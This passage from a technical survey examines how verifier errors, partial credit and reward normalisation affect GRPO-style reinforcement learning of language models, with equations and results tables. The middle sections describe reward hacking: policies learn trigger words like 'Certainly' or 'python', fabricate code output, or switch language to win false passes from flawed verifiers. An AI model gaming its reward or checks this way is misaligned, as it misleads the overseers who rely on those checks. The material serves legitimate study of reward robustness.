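They conclude that noise with a positive $J$ changes the rate of learning but not its eventual outcome. The change in rate can be large. In their model, $p$ eventually falls as $1/t^2$ if there are no false negatives, but only as $1/t$ if there are any. Cutting the remaining errors to a hundredth then takes 100 times as long instead of 10 times. Real runs stop before learning has converged, so a delay often shows up as lower final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that, with $J$ at 0.3, Rad and colleagues' models reached 16.0% when most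 of the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, against 20.8% with clean rewards. Based on the equation, one reason for the gap between the two noisy results may be that false positives add more variance while most answers are wrong, so GRPO divides by a larger $\sigma$.

El Mansouri and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion, that noise lowers final accuracy however long training lasts. The two results are compatible because El Mansouri and colleagues include a KL penalty and Rad and colleagues' main analysis does not. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the starting odds of a correct answer by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers. Flips with a retention factor of 0.7 reduce $\Delta$ from 1 to 0.7. With $\beta = 0.5$, a model that starts at 25% accuracy would end at 71% with clean rewards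 but only 57% with noisy ones.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, simple arithmetic can undo the bias. El Mansouri and colleagues replace the observed reward with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - a}{1-a-b}.$$

When 10% of wrong answers pass and 20% of correct answers fail, the corrected reward is 1.286 for a pass and −0.143 for a fail. A correct answer's average reward is then $0.8 \times 1.286 - 0.2 \times 0.143 = 1$, and a wrong answer's is 0. The correction restores the average reward but doesn't recover the lost information, and it enlarges the random errors by a factor that grows without limit as $a+b$ approaches 1.

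Ordinary GRPO would cancel this correction, which only shifts and rescales the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either use Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, or divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without the flips. They tested the case of 10% false positives and 20% false negatives on two sets of mathematics problems, using Dr. GRPO:

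| Model | Problems | Clean rewards | Noisy rewards | Noisy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 45.2% |

The same noise lowered one model's result by less than 2 points and another's by nearly 13, so the retention factor alone is a poor predictor of the final drop. Gupta and Joshi add that these runs didn't use clipping, and that restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points.

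Surprisingly, the corrected Llama-3.2-1B beat the same model trained on clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may act as regularisation. A simpler possible explanation is that the KL penalty was too strong to begin with, and some of the benefit came from weakening it. With one pair of error rates for all prompts, the correction in Dr. GRPO multiplies every advantage by $1/0.7$, which is the same as weakening the KL penalty by 30% and raising the learning rate.

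Outside such experiments, developers have to measure the error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems, created wrong answers by altering numbers in half of the correct ones, and counted the reward model's mistakes. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2% of the wrong answers and rejected 39% of the correct ones. Correcting for these errors raised Llama-3.2-1B's score from 52.5% to 59.2%. Another method, which Gupta and Joshi call forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate, which developers can estimate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second verifier.

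Both methods assume that all correct answers are equally likely to be wrongly rejected, which is rarely true of real verifiers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests mathematics verifiers by rewriting the reference answer in ways that can't change its meaning, so every rejection must be an error. A trailing full stop or line break caused most of the failures. An overall error rate doesn't show this dependence on formatting, and a policy can learn to leave out full stops.

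### Two studies that seem to disagree

In 2026, two research teams published apparently opposite conclusions about how much error this kind of training can tolerate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained language models on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. Each time a problem came up, the model wrote a group of 16 programs. With probability $p$, independently each time, the researchers inverted all the group's test results. This reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so the expected advantage is $(1-p)A - pA = (1-2p)A$. The factor $1-2p$ is the retention factor with $a = b = p$.

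| Groups inverted | Signal retained | Qwen3 8B's mean test reward late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

Before training, the model scored 0.487. The loss at 20% is only 0.6 points, but with 90 validation problems and four runs, the 95% interval ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

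Whole-group inversion is a mild form of noise. When Plesner and colleagues instead inverted the results of individual programs, again with a probability of 10%, Qwen3 8B's best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, and GLM4 9B's fell from 0.905 to 0.866. Both methods retain 0.8 of the signal on average. The difference probably comes from problems that the model has already mastered. If all 16 programs are correct, inverting the whole group leaves 16 equal rewards and no update. Inverting programs independently produces at least one false failure 81% of the time, and the update then makes a correct program less likely.

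*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studied wrong answer keys instead of wrong verdicts. Shao and colleagues had earlier trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose answer keys were meant to be the model's own mistakes, and the result came within 5 points of clean training on MATH-500, a standard test. Zhu and Kang rechecked those answer keys with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, a second language model and manual inspection, and found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. They removed these problems and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769.

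Compared with training on clean labels, training with every label wrong lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME problems and 8.5 on AMC problems. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The average drop in accuracy across the tests grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% of labels wrong to 9.8 with all of them wrong. Zhu and Kang also corrected 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 62% of them. Five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

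The leftover correct labels help explain why earlier training on wrong labels looked so harmless. They can't explain Plesner and colleagues' result, which came from inverting real test results rather than from a mislabelled dataset. A better candidate explanation is that Plesner and colleagues' errors changed each time a problem came up, while Zhu and Kang's stayed the same.

On a problem with a wrong label, correct answers always fail, so $b = 1$ and the retention factor is $1 - a - 1 = -a$. This is negative whenever any of the model's wrong answers match the label, which happens often because the labels came from the model itself. The average training reward was 149% higher on the wrong labels than on the clean ones. If half the labels are wrong, the retention factor averaged over all problems can still be well above zero, but training pushes the model in the wrong direction on the mislabeled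 half. A correction that scales every problem's signal by the same number can't fix this. At 50% noise, Zhu and Kang tested five modified algorithms, including forward correction with the true error rates, and all of them ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO on clean data.

But repeatability doesn't explain the whole disagreement. At 10% noise, the losses in the two studies, 0.6 and 1.5 points, barely conflict. At 50%, fresh random inversions did far more damage than wrong labels because they left no signal on any problem, while half of Zhu and Kang's problems still had perfect labels. The percentages measure different things, and the studies also used different models and tasks.

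### Random and repeatable errors on the same task

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it adds different errors to the same verifier. The models learned to add and subtract strings of decimal numbers. Every training problem was new, so an error could recur on a kind of answer but not on a particular problem. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct after training. Before training, it was 21% for Qwen3-1.7B and 16% for OLMo3-7B.

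| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

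Random errors usually lowered scores by only a few points, even at a rate of 50%, while repeatable false positives lowered them by at least 16 points and sometimes to nearly zero. Repeatable false negatives did little harm because the policy could write correct answers in another way that the verifier accepted. In an extreme case, the verifier marked every correct answer in English wrong, and Qwen learned to reply in Chinese.

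The two opposed studies differ in an important way, but "random or repeatable" describes the difference too crudely. Gupta and Joshi's synthesis of 58 studies (October 2026) puts more weight on whether the policy can learn to trigger the error. It attributes the disagreement to the difference between random flips and wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes. It also describes a repeatable error that did little damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained on MBPP's original tests, which let some wrong programs through. The training reward rose by 8.4 points, but accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed, and false positives did not become more common over 800 steps.

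The synthesis is less convincing when it classes Zhu and Kang's wrong labels as errors a policy can't exploit. Their model earned more reward from wrong labels than from right ones by keeping its old mistakes. It had no single trick that worked on every problem, which may be why it lost 10 points and not 80. Random noise isn't always safe either. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, although a retention factor of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. Of the 46 training studies they cover, 44 used a Qwen model.

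### Why a policy can learn one kind of error and not the other

Any observed reward splits into three parts:

$$\tilde r = r^*(x,y) + e(x,y) + \eta.$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is the average error on that output, and $\eta$ is the part of the error that varies between gradings. Since $\eta$ has a mean of zero, it drops out of the expected gradient, and training maximises $r^* + e$. If $e$ depends only on whether the answer is correct, as with random flips, $r^* + e$ still favours correct answers as long as $J$ is positive. If $e$ depends on a word or a format, the gradient also pushes the model towards that word or format.

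Suppose a model is right 20% of the time and begins 10% of its answers with "Certainly", regardless of whether they are right. One verifier passes a random 10% of wrong answers. Another passes every answer that begins with "Certainly". Both accept all correct answers and start with a false-positive rate of 10%, a retention factor of 0.9 and an average reward of 0.28. Under the random verifier, answers with "Certainly" also earn 0.28 on average, so their average advantage is zero. A wrong answer that passes by luck becomes a little more probable, but the next answer like it will probably fail and undo the change. Under the keyword verifier, every answer with "Certainly" has an advantage of +0.72 and the others average −0.08, so training makes the word more common.

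As answers that exploit the systematic verifier's error spread, its false-positive rate climbs towards 100% and the retention factor falls towards zero. Eventually every answer passes, the reward variance is zero and learning stops. Under the random verifier, the false-positive rate stays at 10%. You therefore can't distinguish the two verifiers by measuring their error rates before training.

Whether accuracy stalls or collapses depends on the quality of the answers that contain the trigger, which Egashira and colleagues measure as their average true advantage. "Certainly" tended to precede sound working, so accuracy levelled off. With "python", the models wrote code they could not run and then made up its output, so the reward reinforced behaviour that produced wrong answers.

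A policy can exploit an error that happens only some of the time, but only if doing so earns more reward than the alternatives. When the "python" error occurred 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse and then partly recovered. At 50%, neither model exploited it. This fits the idea of a race between learning the trick and learning honest arithmetic, because a trick that earns 0.5 on average earns less than honest arithmetic once the model can solve more than half the problems.

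The reward curve rises whether the model is learning to give correct answers or wrong answers that the verifier accepts, so it doesn't show which is happening. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a developer can observe during this kind of training is, in general, not enough to detect these accepted errors. The paper proposes auditing some of the answers for correctness and adding a correction based on the results. At the current policy, this makes accepted errors less probable and correct answers more probable, provided the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward for the errors.

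## Pass-or-fail rewards, partial credit and smoothing

Even an error-free verifier can leave a policy with nothing to learn from. As the eight-answer example showed, GRPO gets no gradient from a group whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, and its attempts are independent, a group of $G$ answers is uniform with probability $(1-p)^G + p^G$. For groups of eight, this gives:

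| Success rate | All wrong | All correct | Groups that give a gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.3% | under 0.1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 43.0% | under 0.1% | 57.0% |
| 25% | 10.0% | under 0.1% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 90% | under 0.1% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 99% | under 0.1% | 92.3% | 7.7% |

With 8 answers per group, fewer than 1% of groups are wasted when the success rate is 50%. When the success rate is 1%, 92% of groups are wasted, and these are the problems on which the policy has the most to learn. Increasing the group size to 64 means that 47% of groups contain at least one success at a 1% success rate, but it requires eight times as much sampling.

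When only one answer in a group of $G$ is correct, the update is large because that answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for a group of eight and 7.9 for a group of 64. Training can therefore alternate between almost no gradient and sudden jumps. *ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. The gradient almost vanished when most groups in a batch contained answers that all received the same reward, and it spiked when a few answers changed from wrong to right. On MATH, the gradient vanished often after about 2,000 steps, and test accuracy also fluctuated.

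### Filtering out uniform groups

DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Yu and colleagues released in 2025, drops uniform groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full of useful ones. If three quarters of a batch's groups are uniform, plain GRPO averages in their zero contributions, so the update is a quarter as large as the useful groups alone would make it. Filtering restores the update's size without changing its average direction, because the discarded groups contributed nothing to it.

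Filtering makes each update steadier but adds no information. At a 1% success rate, the policy has to generate about 100 answers to get one useful group of eight. If it never solves a problem, filtering removes that problem from training. To learn from such problems, the policy needs a reward that distinguishes between wrong answers.

### What grading gives up

A graded reward does this, but it usually reduces the spread of scores in groups that were already useful. If a reward $r$ lies between 0 and 1, then $r^2 \le r$, so the average of $r^2$ is at most the average of $r$. Writing that average as $\mu$,

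$$\operatorname{Var}[r] = \mathbb{E}[r^2] - \mu^2 \;\le\; \mu - \mu^2 = \mu(1-\mu).$$

The two sides are equal only if every score is 0 or 1, so a binary reward has the largest possible variance for a given average, the $p(1-p)$ given earlier. With an average of 0.5, that variance is 0.25, compared with about 0.083 for scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.

Suppose a policy writes eight programs for each of two problems, and each problem has ten tests. The binary reward is 1 for passing all ten, and the graded reward is the share of tests passed.

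| Tests passed by the eight programs | Variance, binary | Variance, graded |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 7, 7, 5, 5, 3, 3 | 0.188 | 0.067 |
| 7, 7, 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0.024 |

Grading cuts the variance of the first group by almost two thirds, but it makes the second group useful. Low variance slows learning, so whether grading helps overall depends on how many groups resemble the second.

GRPO changes this trade-off by dividing the advantages in each group by the group's standard deviation. A program that passes seven tests in the second group gets an advantage of +1.44, while one that passes all ten in the first group gets +1.45. GRPO therefore reinforces the best program in a weak group about as strongly as a fully correct program in another group.

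Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniDiagram*, use the same bound to argue that graded rewards are better because they *lower* the variance. They train models to write code that draws diagrams. Another model answers a list of questions about each finished diagram, and the main part of the reward is the average score over those questions. Yang and colleagues argue that lower variance in this average means less noise in the gradient.

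This appears to contradict the finding that low variance slows learning, but the two claims concern different kinds of variation. Differences in quality between diagrams are the signal, and differences between repeated gradings of the same diagram are noise. If each of $N$ question scores has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1 + (N-1)\rho}{N}.$$

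Averaging the scores from ten questions with independent grading errors cuts the noise variance to a tenth. The true scores are probably correlated, since a badly laid-out diagram fails many questions at once. If their correlation is 0.5, averaging cuts their variance only to 55%, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises 5.5 times. Averaging can therefore help even though it lowers the total variance.

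Reinforcement learning raised the share of the smaller model's diagrams that rendered successfully from 88.6% to 93.0% on one task, but none of the ablations (experiments that remove or replace one component) compared the graded reward with a pass-or-fail version.

### Partial credit for intermediate answers

A program's tests can serve as grades, but a mathematics problem usually has only a final answer. To create intermediate grades, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, use a language model to break each problem into sub-questions before training starts. The policy receives the sub-questions without their answers, and a rule-based verifier checks each answer the policy gives.

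Half of the reward is for the sub-questions and half is for the final answer. With $m$ sub-questions, each correct sub-answer earns $0.5/m$, but only if every earlier one is also correct. A correct final answer earns 0.5, but only if all the sub-answers are correct. A policy that answers the first two of four sub-questions correctly and misses the third earns 0.25 whatever it writes afterwards, so it can't collect credit for lucky guesses later in the chain.

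The policy first makes eight attempts at the original problem and gets the ordinary pass-or-fail reward if at least half are correct. Otherwise, it tries again with the sub-questions and can earn partial credit. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on 2,400 problems in this way and measured its average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
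|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail GRPO | 55.80% |
| Same procedure without sub-question rewards | 56.89% |
| Sub-questions on every problem | 58.54% |
| Sub-questions assigned by fixed difficulty labels | 58.88% |
| Sub-questions on problems the policy currently fails | 65.86% |

Partial credit added 10 points when given only on problems the policy was failing, but less than 3 when given on every problem. This is expected if partial credit helps mainly by giving varied rewards to groups that would otherwise be uniform. But the sub-questions also act as hints, and even before training the model solved more problems when it saw them. The method also gives the policy a second set of attempts at hard problems. Partial credit may therefore account for only part of the 10-point gain.

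A second training stage deals with groups in which every answer is correct. A language model labels each step of a correct solution as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error, and the reward is higher for short solutions with a high share of useful steps. Wrong answers still get zero. This stage mainly made answers more concise, cutting their average length from 6,948 tokens to 5,815, while accuracy rose only slightly, from 65.86% to 66.35%.

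### Adding random noise to the scores

Wei and colleagues propose reward dithering (ReDit), a remedy that needs much less computation. It adds a small random number with a mean of zero to every score before GRPO computes the advantages. The scores in a group are then almost never identical, so almost every group produces an update. They report that, on average, ReDit matched ordinary GRPO's performance with about 10% of the training steps and did 4% better when both trained for a similar time.

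These gains are large for a method that adds no information about the answers. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns the noise into advantages of ordinary size, and would do so even if the noise were ten times smaller. About half of the wrong answers become more probable and half less probable, by chance. In a group with one correct answer, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.331 before noise is added, so the noise makes little difference.

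Wei and colleagues justify dithering partly with Razin and colleagues' theorem that low reward variance makes learning slow. But the variance in that theorem comes from differences between outputs' scores. Fresh noise doesn't change any output's average score, so a prompt with no expected gradient before dithering still has none afterwards.

Wei and colleagues also suggest that dithering encourages exploration by giving varied rewards to partially correct answers. But the noise doesn't depend on an answer's content, so it can't give those answers higher rewards on average. It could still help exploration in a weaker sense, by randomly changing the policy on problems where it wouldn't otherwise change, until the policy happens to produce a correct answer.

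When the policy has already mastered a problem and all eight answers are correct, dithering makes some of them less probable for no reason, much as Plesner and colleagues' random inversions of individual results did. Adding noise only to groups that are entirely wrong would avoid this, and comparing that version with standard ReDit would help show where the benefit comes from.

### Smooth scores for numerical answers

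When the answer is a number, the reward can depend on how close the policy gets. Jiao, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Operator*, train models to estimate distances, depths and sizes from images and video. If $e$ is the squared error of an estimate, the reward is

$$\tilde r = \frac{2}{1 + \exp(k e)}.$$

A perfect estimate earns a reward of 1, and $k$ controls how fast the reward falls as the error grows. With $k=1$ and distances in metres, a 1-metre error earns 0.54 and a 10-centimetre error earns 0.995. With $k=100$, the 1-metre error earns almost nothing and the 10-centimetre error earns 0.54. As $k$ increases further, the reward approaches a pass-or-fail test for an exact answer.

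Smoothing alone did not help. The table shows the model's accuracy on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning from video, and the number of steps it took to reach 95% of its best accuracy.

| Training method | Accuracy | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO, binary reward | 54.4% | 310 |
| Plain GRPO, smooth reward with fixed $k$ | 53.8% | 390 |
| Modified GRPO, smooth reward with fixed $k$ | 55.4% | 250 |
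| Modified GRPO, $k$ rising linearly | 58.9% | 150 |
| Modified GRPO, $k$ rising along an S-shaped curve | 60.0% | 130 |

The drop from 54.4% to 53.8% is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign of the improvement that a denser reward should bring. Jiao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's normalisation, which they say obscures small differences between estimates.

A smooth reward makes every group contribute to the update, even groups where the differences hardly matter. Suppose half the estimates in a group earn 0.02 and the other half earn 0.01. All of them are poor, and a binary reward would give no update. With the smooth reward, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages become +1 and −1, as large as those in a group where half the estimates are perfect and half are useless.

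The modified method multiplies each advantage by the smooth reward, which shrinks the advantages in the same group from +1 and −1 to +0.02 and −0.01. The direct effect is to suppress updates from low-scoring groups, although Jiao and colleagues present the change as a way to recover the signal in those groups. The change also shrinks the large negative advantages of bad estimates, so the policy learns more from good estimates than from bad ones.

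Raising $k$ during training made a larger difference than changing GRPO. With a fixed $k$, the modified method beat the binary reward by only 1 point. Raising $k$ from 1 to 100 added another 4.6 points. The best run therefore gave credit for rough estimates at the start of training and almost none by the end.

### How partial credit can stall learning

A policy that earns partial credit may stop improving, like the policy in the earlier example that got stuck on a mediocre output. Shang and colleagues trace this to how fast each output's logit grows. The growth rate is the output's probability times its advantage, so a common output with a small advantage can gain faster than a rare one with a large advantage.

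One of their simulations has five possible outputs. The best has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad ones each have a reward of −1 and a probability of 15%. The average reward is zero, so each output's advantage equals its reward. In a second version, the mediocre output also has a reward of −1, which lowers the average to −0.9.

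| Output | Starting probability | Logit growth, mediocre output scores 0.8 | Logit growth, mediocre output scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad output | 15% | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the accurate reward, the mediocre output's logit grows eight times as fast as the best output's. Since probabilities must add up to one, the best output becomes less probable at first, even though it has the highest advantage. Once the policy gives the mediocre output nearly every time, the best output has an advantage of only 0.2 and almost never appears, so progress nearly stops. In the second version, the policy moves straight towards the best output.

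Shang and colleagues prove that the delay grows without limit as the best output's starting probability, $\pi_0$, approaches zero. Getting close to the maximum reward takes time at least proportional to $\pi_0^{-14/13}$ when the mediocre output keeps its true reward, but at most proportional to $\pi_0^{-1}$ when that output gets the lowest reward instead.

The guaranteed *ratio* between the times grows much more slowly, as $\pi_0^{-1/13}$. Making the best output a million times rarer multiplies this ratio by less than three, although the true ratio could be larger because the proof gives only a minimum delay. The theorem also assumes that the mediocre output starts with at least 88% of the probability. In the simulations, the same stall occurs when it starts with 50%, both with exact gradients and with gradients estimated from samples.

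The problem can disappear or get worse depending on how similar the outputs are. A program that fails one test because of a small mistake may share most of its code with a correct program, so reinforcing one will probably reinforce the other. Shang and colleagues prove that if the mediocre and best outputs have similar enough features, giving the mediocre one a low reward can prevent the policy from ever reaching the best one. If their features point in opposing directions, rewarding the mediocre output delays learning further and can block it permanently. Partial credit is therefore safest when a partly correct answer is a step towards a fully correct one, and riskiest when it comes from a different approach that doesn't lead to a correct answer.

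### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

From this analysis, Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by their effect on learning instead of their size.

| Error in the proxy reward | Usual effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful | The policy can learn to produce the bad output |
| A bad output scores above average but below the best one, and is more common than the best | Harmful | The policy can stall on the bad output |
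| An output has the wrong score, but the score is below the starting average | Benign | The output loses probability anyway |
| A very rare output has the wrong score | Benign | Its effect on the gradient is tiny |
| A common, mediocre output scores too low | Beneficial | The policy avoids stalling on it |

An error that gives the best output a below-average reward is harmful, because the policy then learns to avoid that output. The guarantee for rare outputs also weakens exponentially with training time, so an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one.

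Whether a scoring rule is accurate depends on what the developer wants. If only a fully correct program has value, the true reward is binary, and giving 0.5 to a half-correct program is an error that can stall learning. If a half-correct program is worth 0.5, the binary reward is inaccurate, but its error may help the policy reach a better program. In both cases, the binary reward works only if the policy sometimes produces a fully correct program.

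### Partial credit for following two instructions

Shang and colleagues tested this trade-off by asking language models to obey two instructions at once. They took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same pair of constraints from IFBench to each. One constraint, for example, requires the response to start with a verb. Different datasets used different pairs. The partial reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the binary reward gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,000 steps, sampling 96 responses per prompt.

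When the model started much better at one constraint than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the binary reward could teach it both. When the two constraints were about equally difficult at the start, both rewards tended to work. Shang and colleagues found similar patterns with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct.

Suppose a model satisfies an easy constraint 60% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time, independently. Under the partial reward, differences on the easy constraint account for 92% of the variance in scores, so early training mostly teaches the model to satisfy that constraint. The binary reward requires satisfying both, which the model does only 1.2% of the time. At that rate, 69% of groups of 96 responses contain at least one full success, compared with 9% of groups of eight.

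This doesn't explain why the model would *stay* stuck. Once it always satisfies the easy constraint, every response earns at least 0.5, and any differences in reward come from the hard constraint. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are the same as under a pass-or-fail reward for the hard constraint alone. If the model still satisfied that constraint 2% of the time, 86% of groups would be useful. A lasting stall therefore suggests that, while learning the easy constraint, the model became less likely to satisfy the hard one, as happens to the best output in the five-output simulation.

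For some pairs with very unequal starting rates, however, the model quickly learned both constraints from partial credit, and in some of these cases it failed to learn them from the binary reward. In the main experiment, the model learned both constraints from the binary reward in only roughly half of the runs and neither in the rest, because success depended on the model happening to produce enough fully correct responses. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs for each model and reported representative ones, so the results show that partial credit can stall learning but not how often it does.

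### Starting with partial credit and then withdrawing it

A developer can use both kinds of reward at different times. Shang and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues on problems that a model almost never solves completely. On these problems, training with partial credit first and then switching to a binary reward gave better results than using the binary reward from the start. Jiao and colleagues make a similar change gradually by raising $k$. Liu and colleagues make it separately for each problem, withdrawing the sub-questions once the policy succeeds in at least half of its attempts.

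The right time to switch from partial credit to a binary reward depends partly on group size. With eight answers per group, a binary reward gives a gradient in 57% of groups at a 10% success rate and in 90% at 25%. Above 25%, partial credit can add a gradient in few other groups, but the risk of stalling on partly correct answers remains. With 96 answers per group, a binary reward gives a gradient in 90% of groups at a success rate of only 2.4%, so the switch could come much earlier.

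## Reward scale, normalisation and extreme values

Multiplying every reward by a constant $c$ makes a plain policy gradient $c$ times as large, which in ordinary gradient ascent is the same as multiplying the learning rate by $c$. Adam largely cancels the change. But neither the learning rate nor Adam can cancel the effect of $c$ on a KL penalty, which doesn't grow with the rewards:

$$c\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = c\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\right).$$

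Multiplying the rewards by 10 makes the penalty 10 times weaker relative to them. Suppose a model solves a problem in 25% of its attempts, $\beta$ is 0.5 and wrong answers earn 0. The reward for a correct answer then determines how far the best policy moves from the starting one.

| Reward for a correct answer | Success rate of the best policy | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28.9% | 0.004 |
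| 1 | 71.1% | 0.47 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 1.39 |

Many developers who use rule-based verifiers omit the penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of outputs that a learned reward model scores accurately, and argue that a rule-based verifier doesn't need this protection. Without the penalty, the reward's scale affects only the step size.

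### Division by the standard deviation

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation, $\sigma$, of the rewards in its group, which cancels the scale of the rewards but also changes how much each prompt counts. With pass-or-fail rewards and eight answers per prompt, this multiplies the advantages by $1/\sigma = 2$ when four answers are correct and by about 3 when only one is.

That doesn't mean that hard prompts get larger updates than medium ones. Bay and Yearick show that if $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the correct and wrong answers, one group's GRPO update is exactly

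$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-).$$

Without the division, the factor is $\sigma^2$. With or without it, an evenly split group gets the largest update if the difference between the two average gradients is the same across groups. The division brings the other groups' updates closer to that one in relative size.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Relative update with division | Relative update without division |
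|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 44% |
| 2 | 87% | 75% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what training maximises. With very large groups, GRPO increases the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, where $p$ is the success rate, instead of the average of $p$. The slope of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so raising a success rate from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

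Bay and Yearick estimated the effect of dividing by the standard deviation of rewards on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates. Division raised the share of the gradient that came from very hard and very easy problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts as well, while the version without division stalled on them.

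Dividing by the group's standard deviation increases the relative size of updates on hard problems, but less so when groups are small. Without division, the average update on a problem with a 5% success rate is 19% as large as on one with a 50% success rate, if the gradients for correct and incorrect answers differ by the same amount on both problems. Division raises this to 44% with very large groups but only to 25% with groups of eight, because most groups of eight contain no correct answer to the harder problem.

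### Small differences and full-sized updates

With graded rewards, division can cause a more serious problem. Suppose a reward model scores four images made from the same prompt. Their true scores are within 0.01 of each other, and the random grading errors are about as large.

| Image | True score | Grading error | Observed score | Advantage from true scores | Advantage from observed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
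| A | 0.700 | +0.007 | 0.707 | −1.31 | +0.82 |
| B | 0.703 | −0.002 | 0.701 | −0.53 | −1.15 |
| C | 0.707 | +0.001 | 0.708 | +0.53 | +1.15 |
| D | 0.710 | −0.008 | 0.702 | +1.31 | −0.82 |

The update makes the worst image more probable and the best one less probable, though other draws of the errors would give better updates. If the errors and the true scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the observed scores put about a quarter of all pairs in the wrong order, so the group still gives the model a useful signal on average.

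Such a group is harmful because of its weight in the batch. Suppose the batch also contains a group whose true scores are 100 times further apart, with grading errors of the same size. Without division, noise accounts for only about 0.02% of the variance in advantages across the two groups. With division, both groups count equally and the share rises to about 25%, because half the variance in the narrow group is noise.

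Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$ also weakens the KL penalty most in groups whose scores differ least. The division multiplies the rewards by $c = 1/\sigma$, so the penalty's coefficient relative to the original scores falls from $\beta$ to $\beta\sigma$. The observed scores in the table have a standard deviation of 0.003, so the penalty is more than 300 times weaker for this group.

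Pass-or-fail rewards can't produce such extreme factors in small groups. In a group of eight with both correct and wrong answers, $\sigma$ is at least 0.331, so dividing by $\sigma$ multiplies the advantages by at most about 3. Graded rewards have no such limit, because their scores can be arbitrarily close together.

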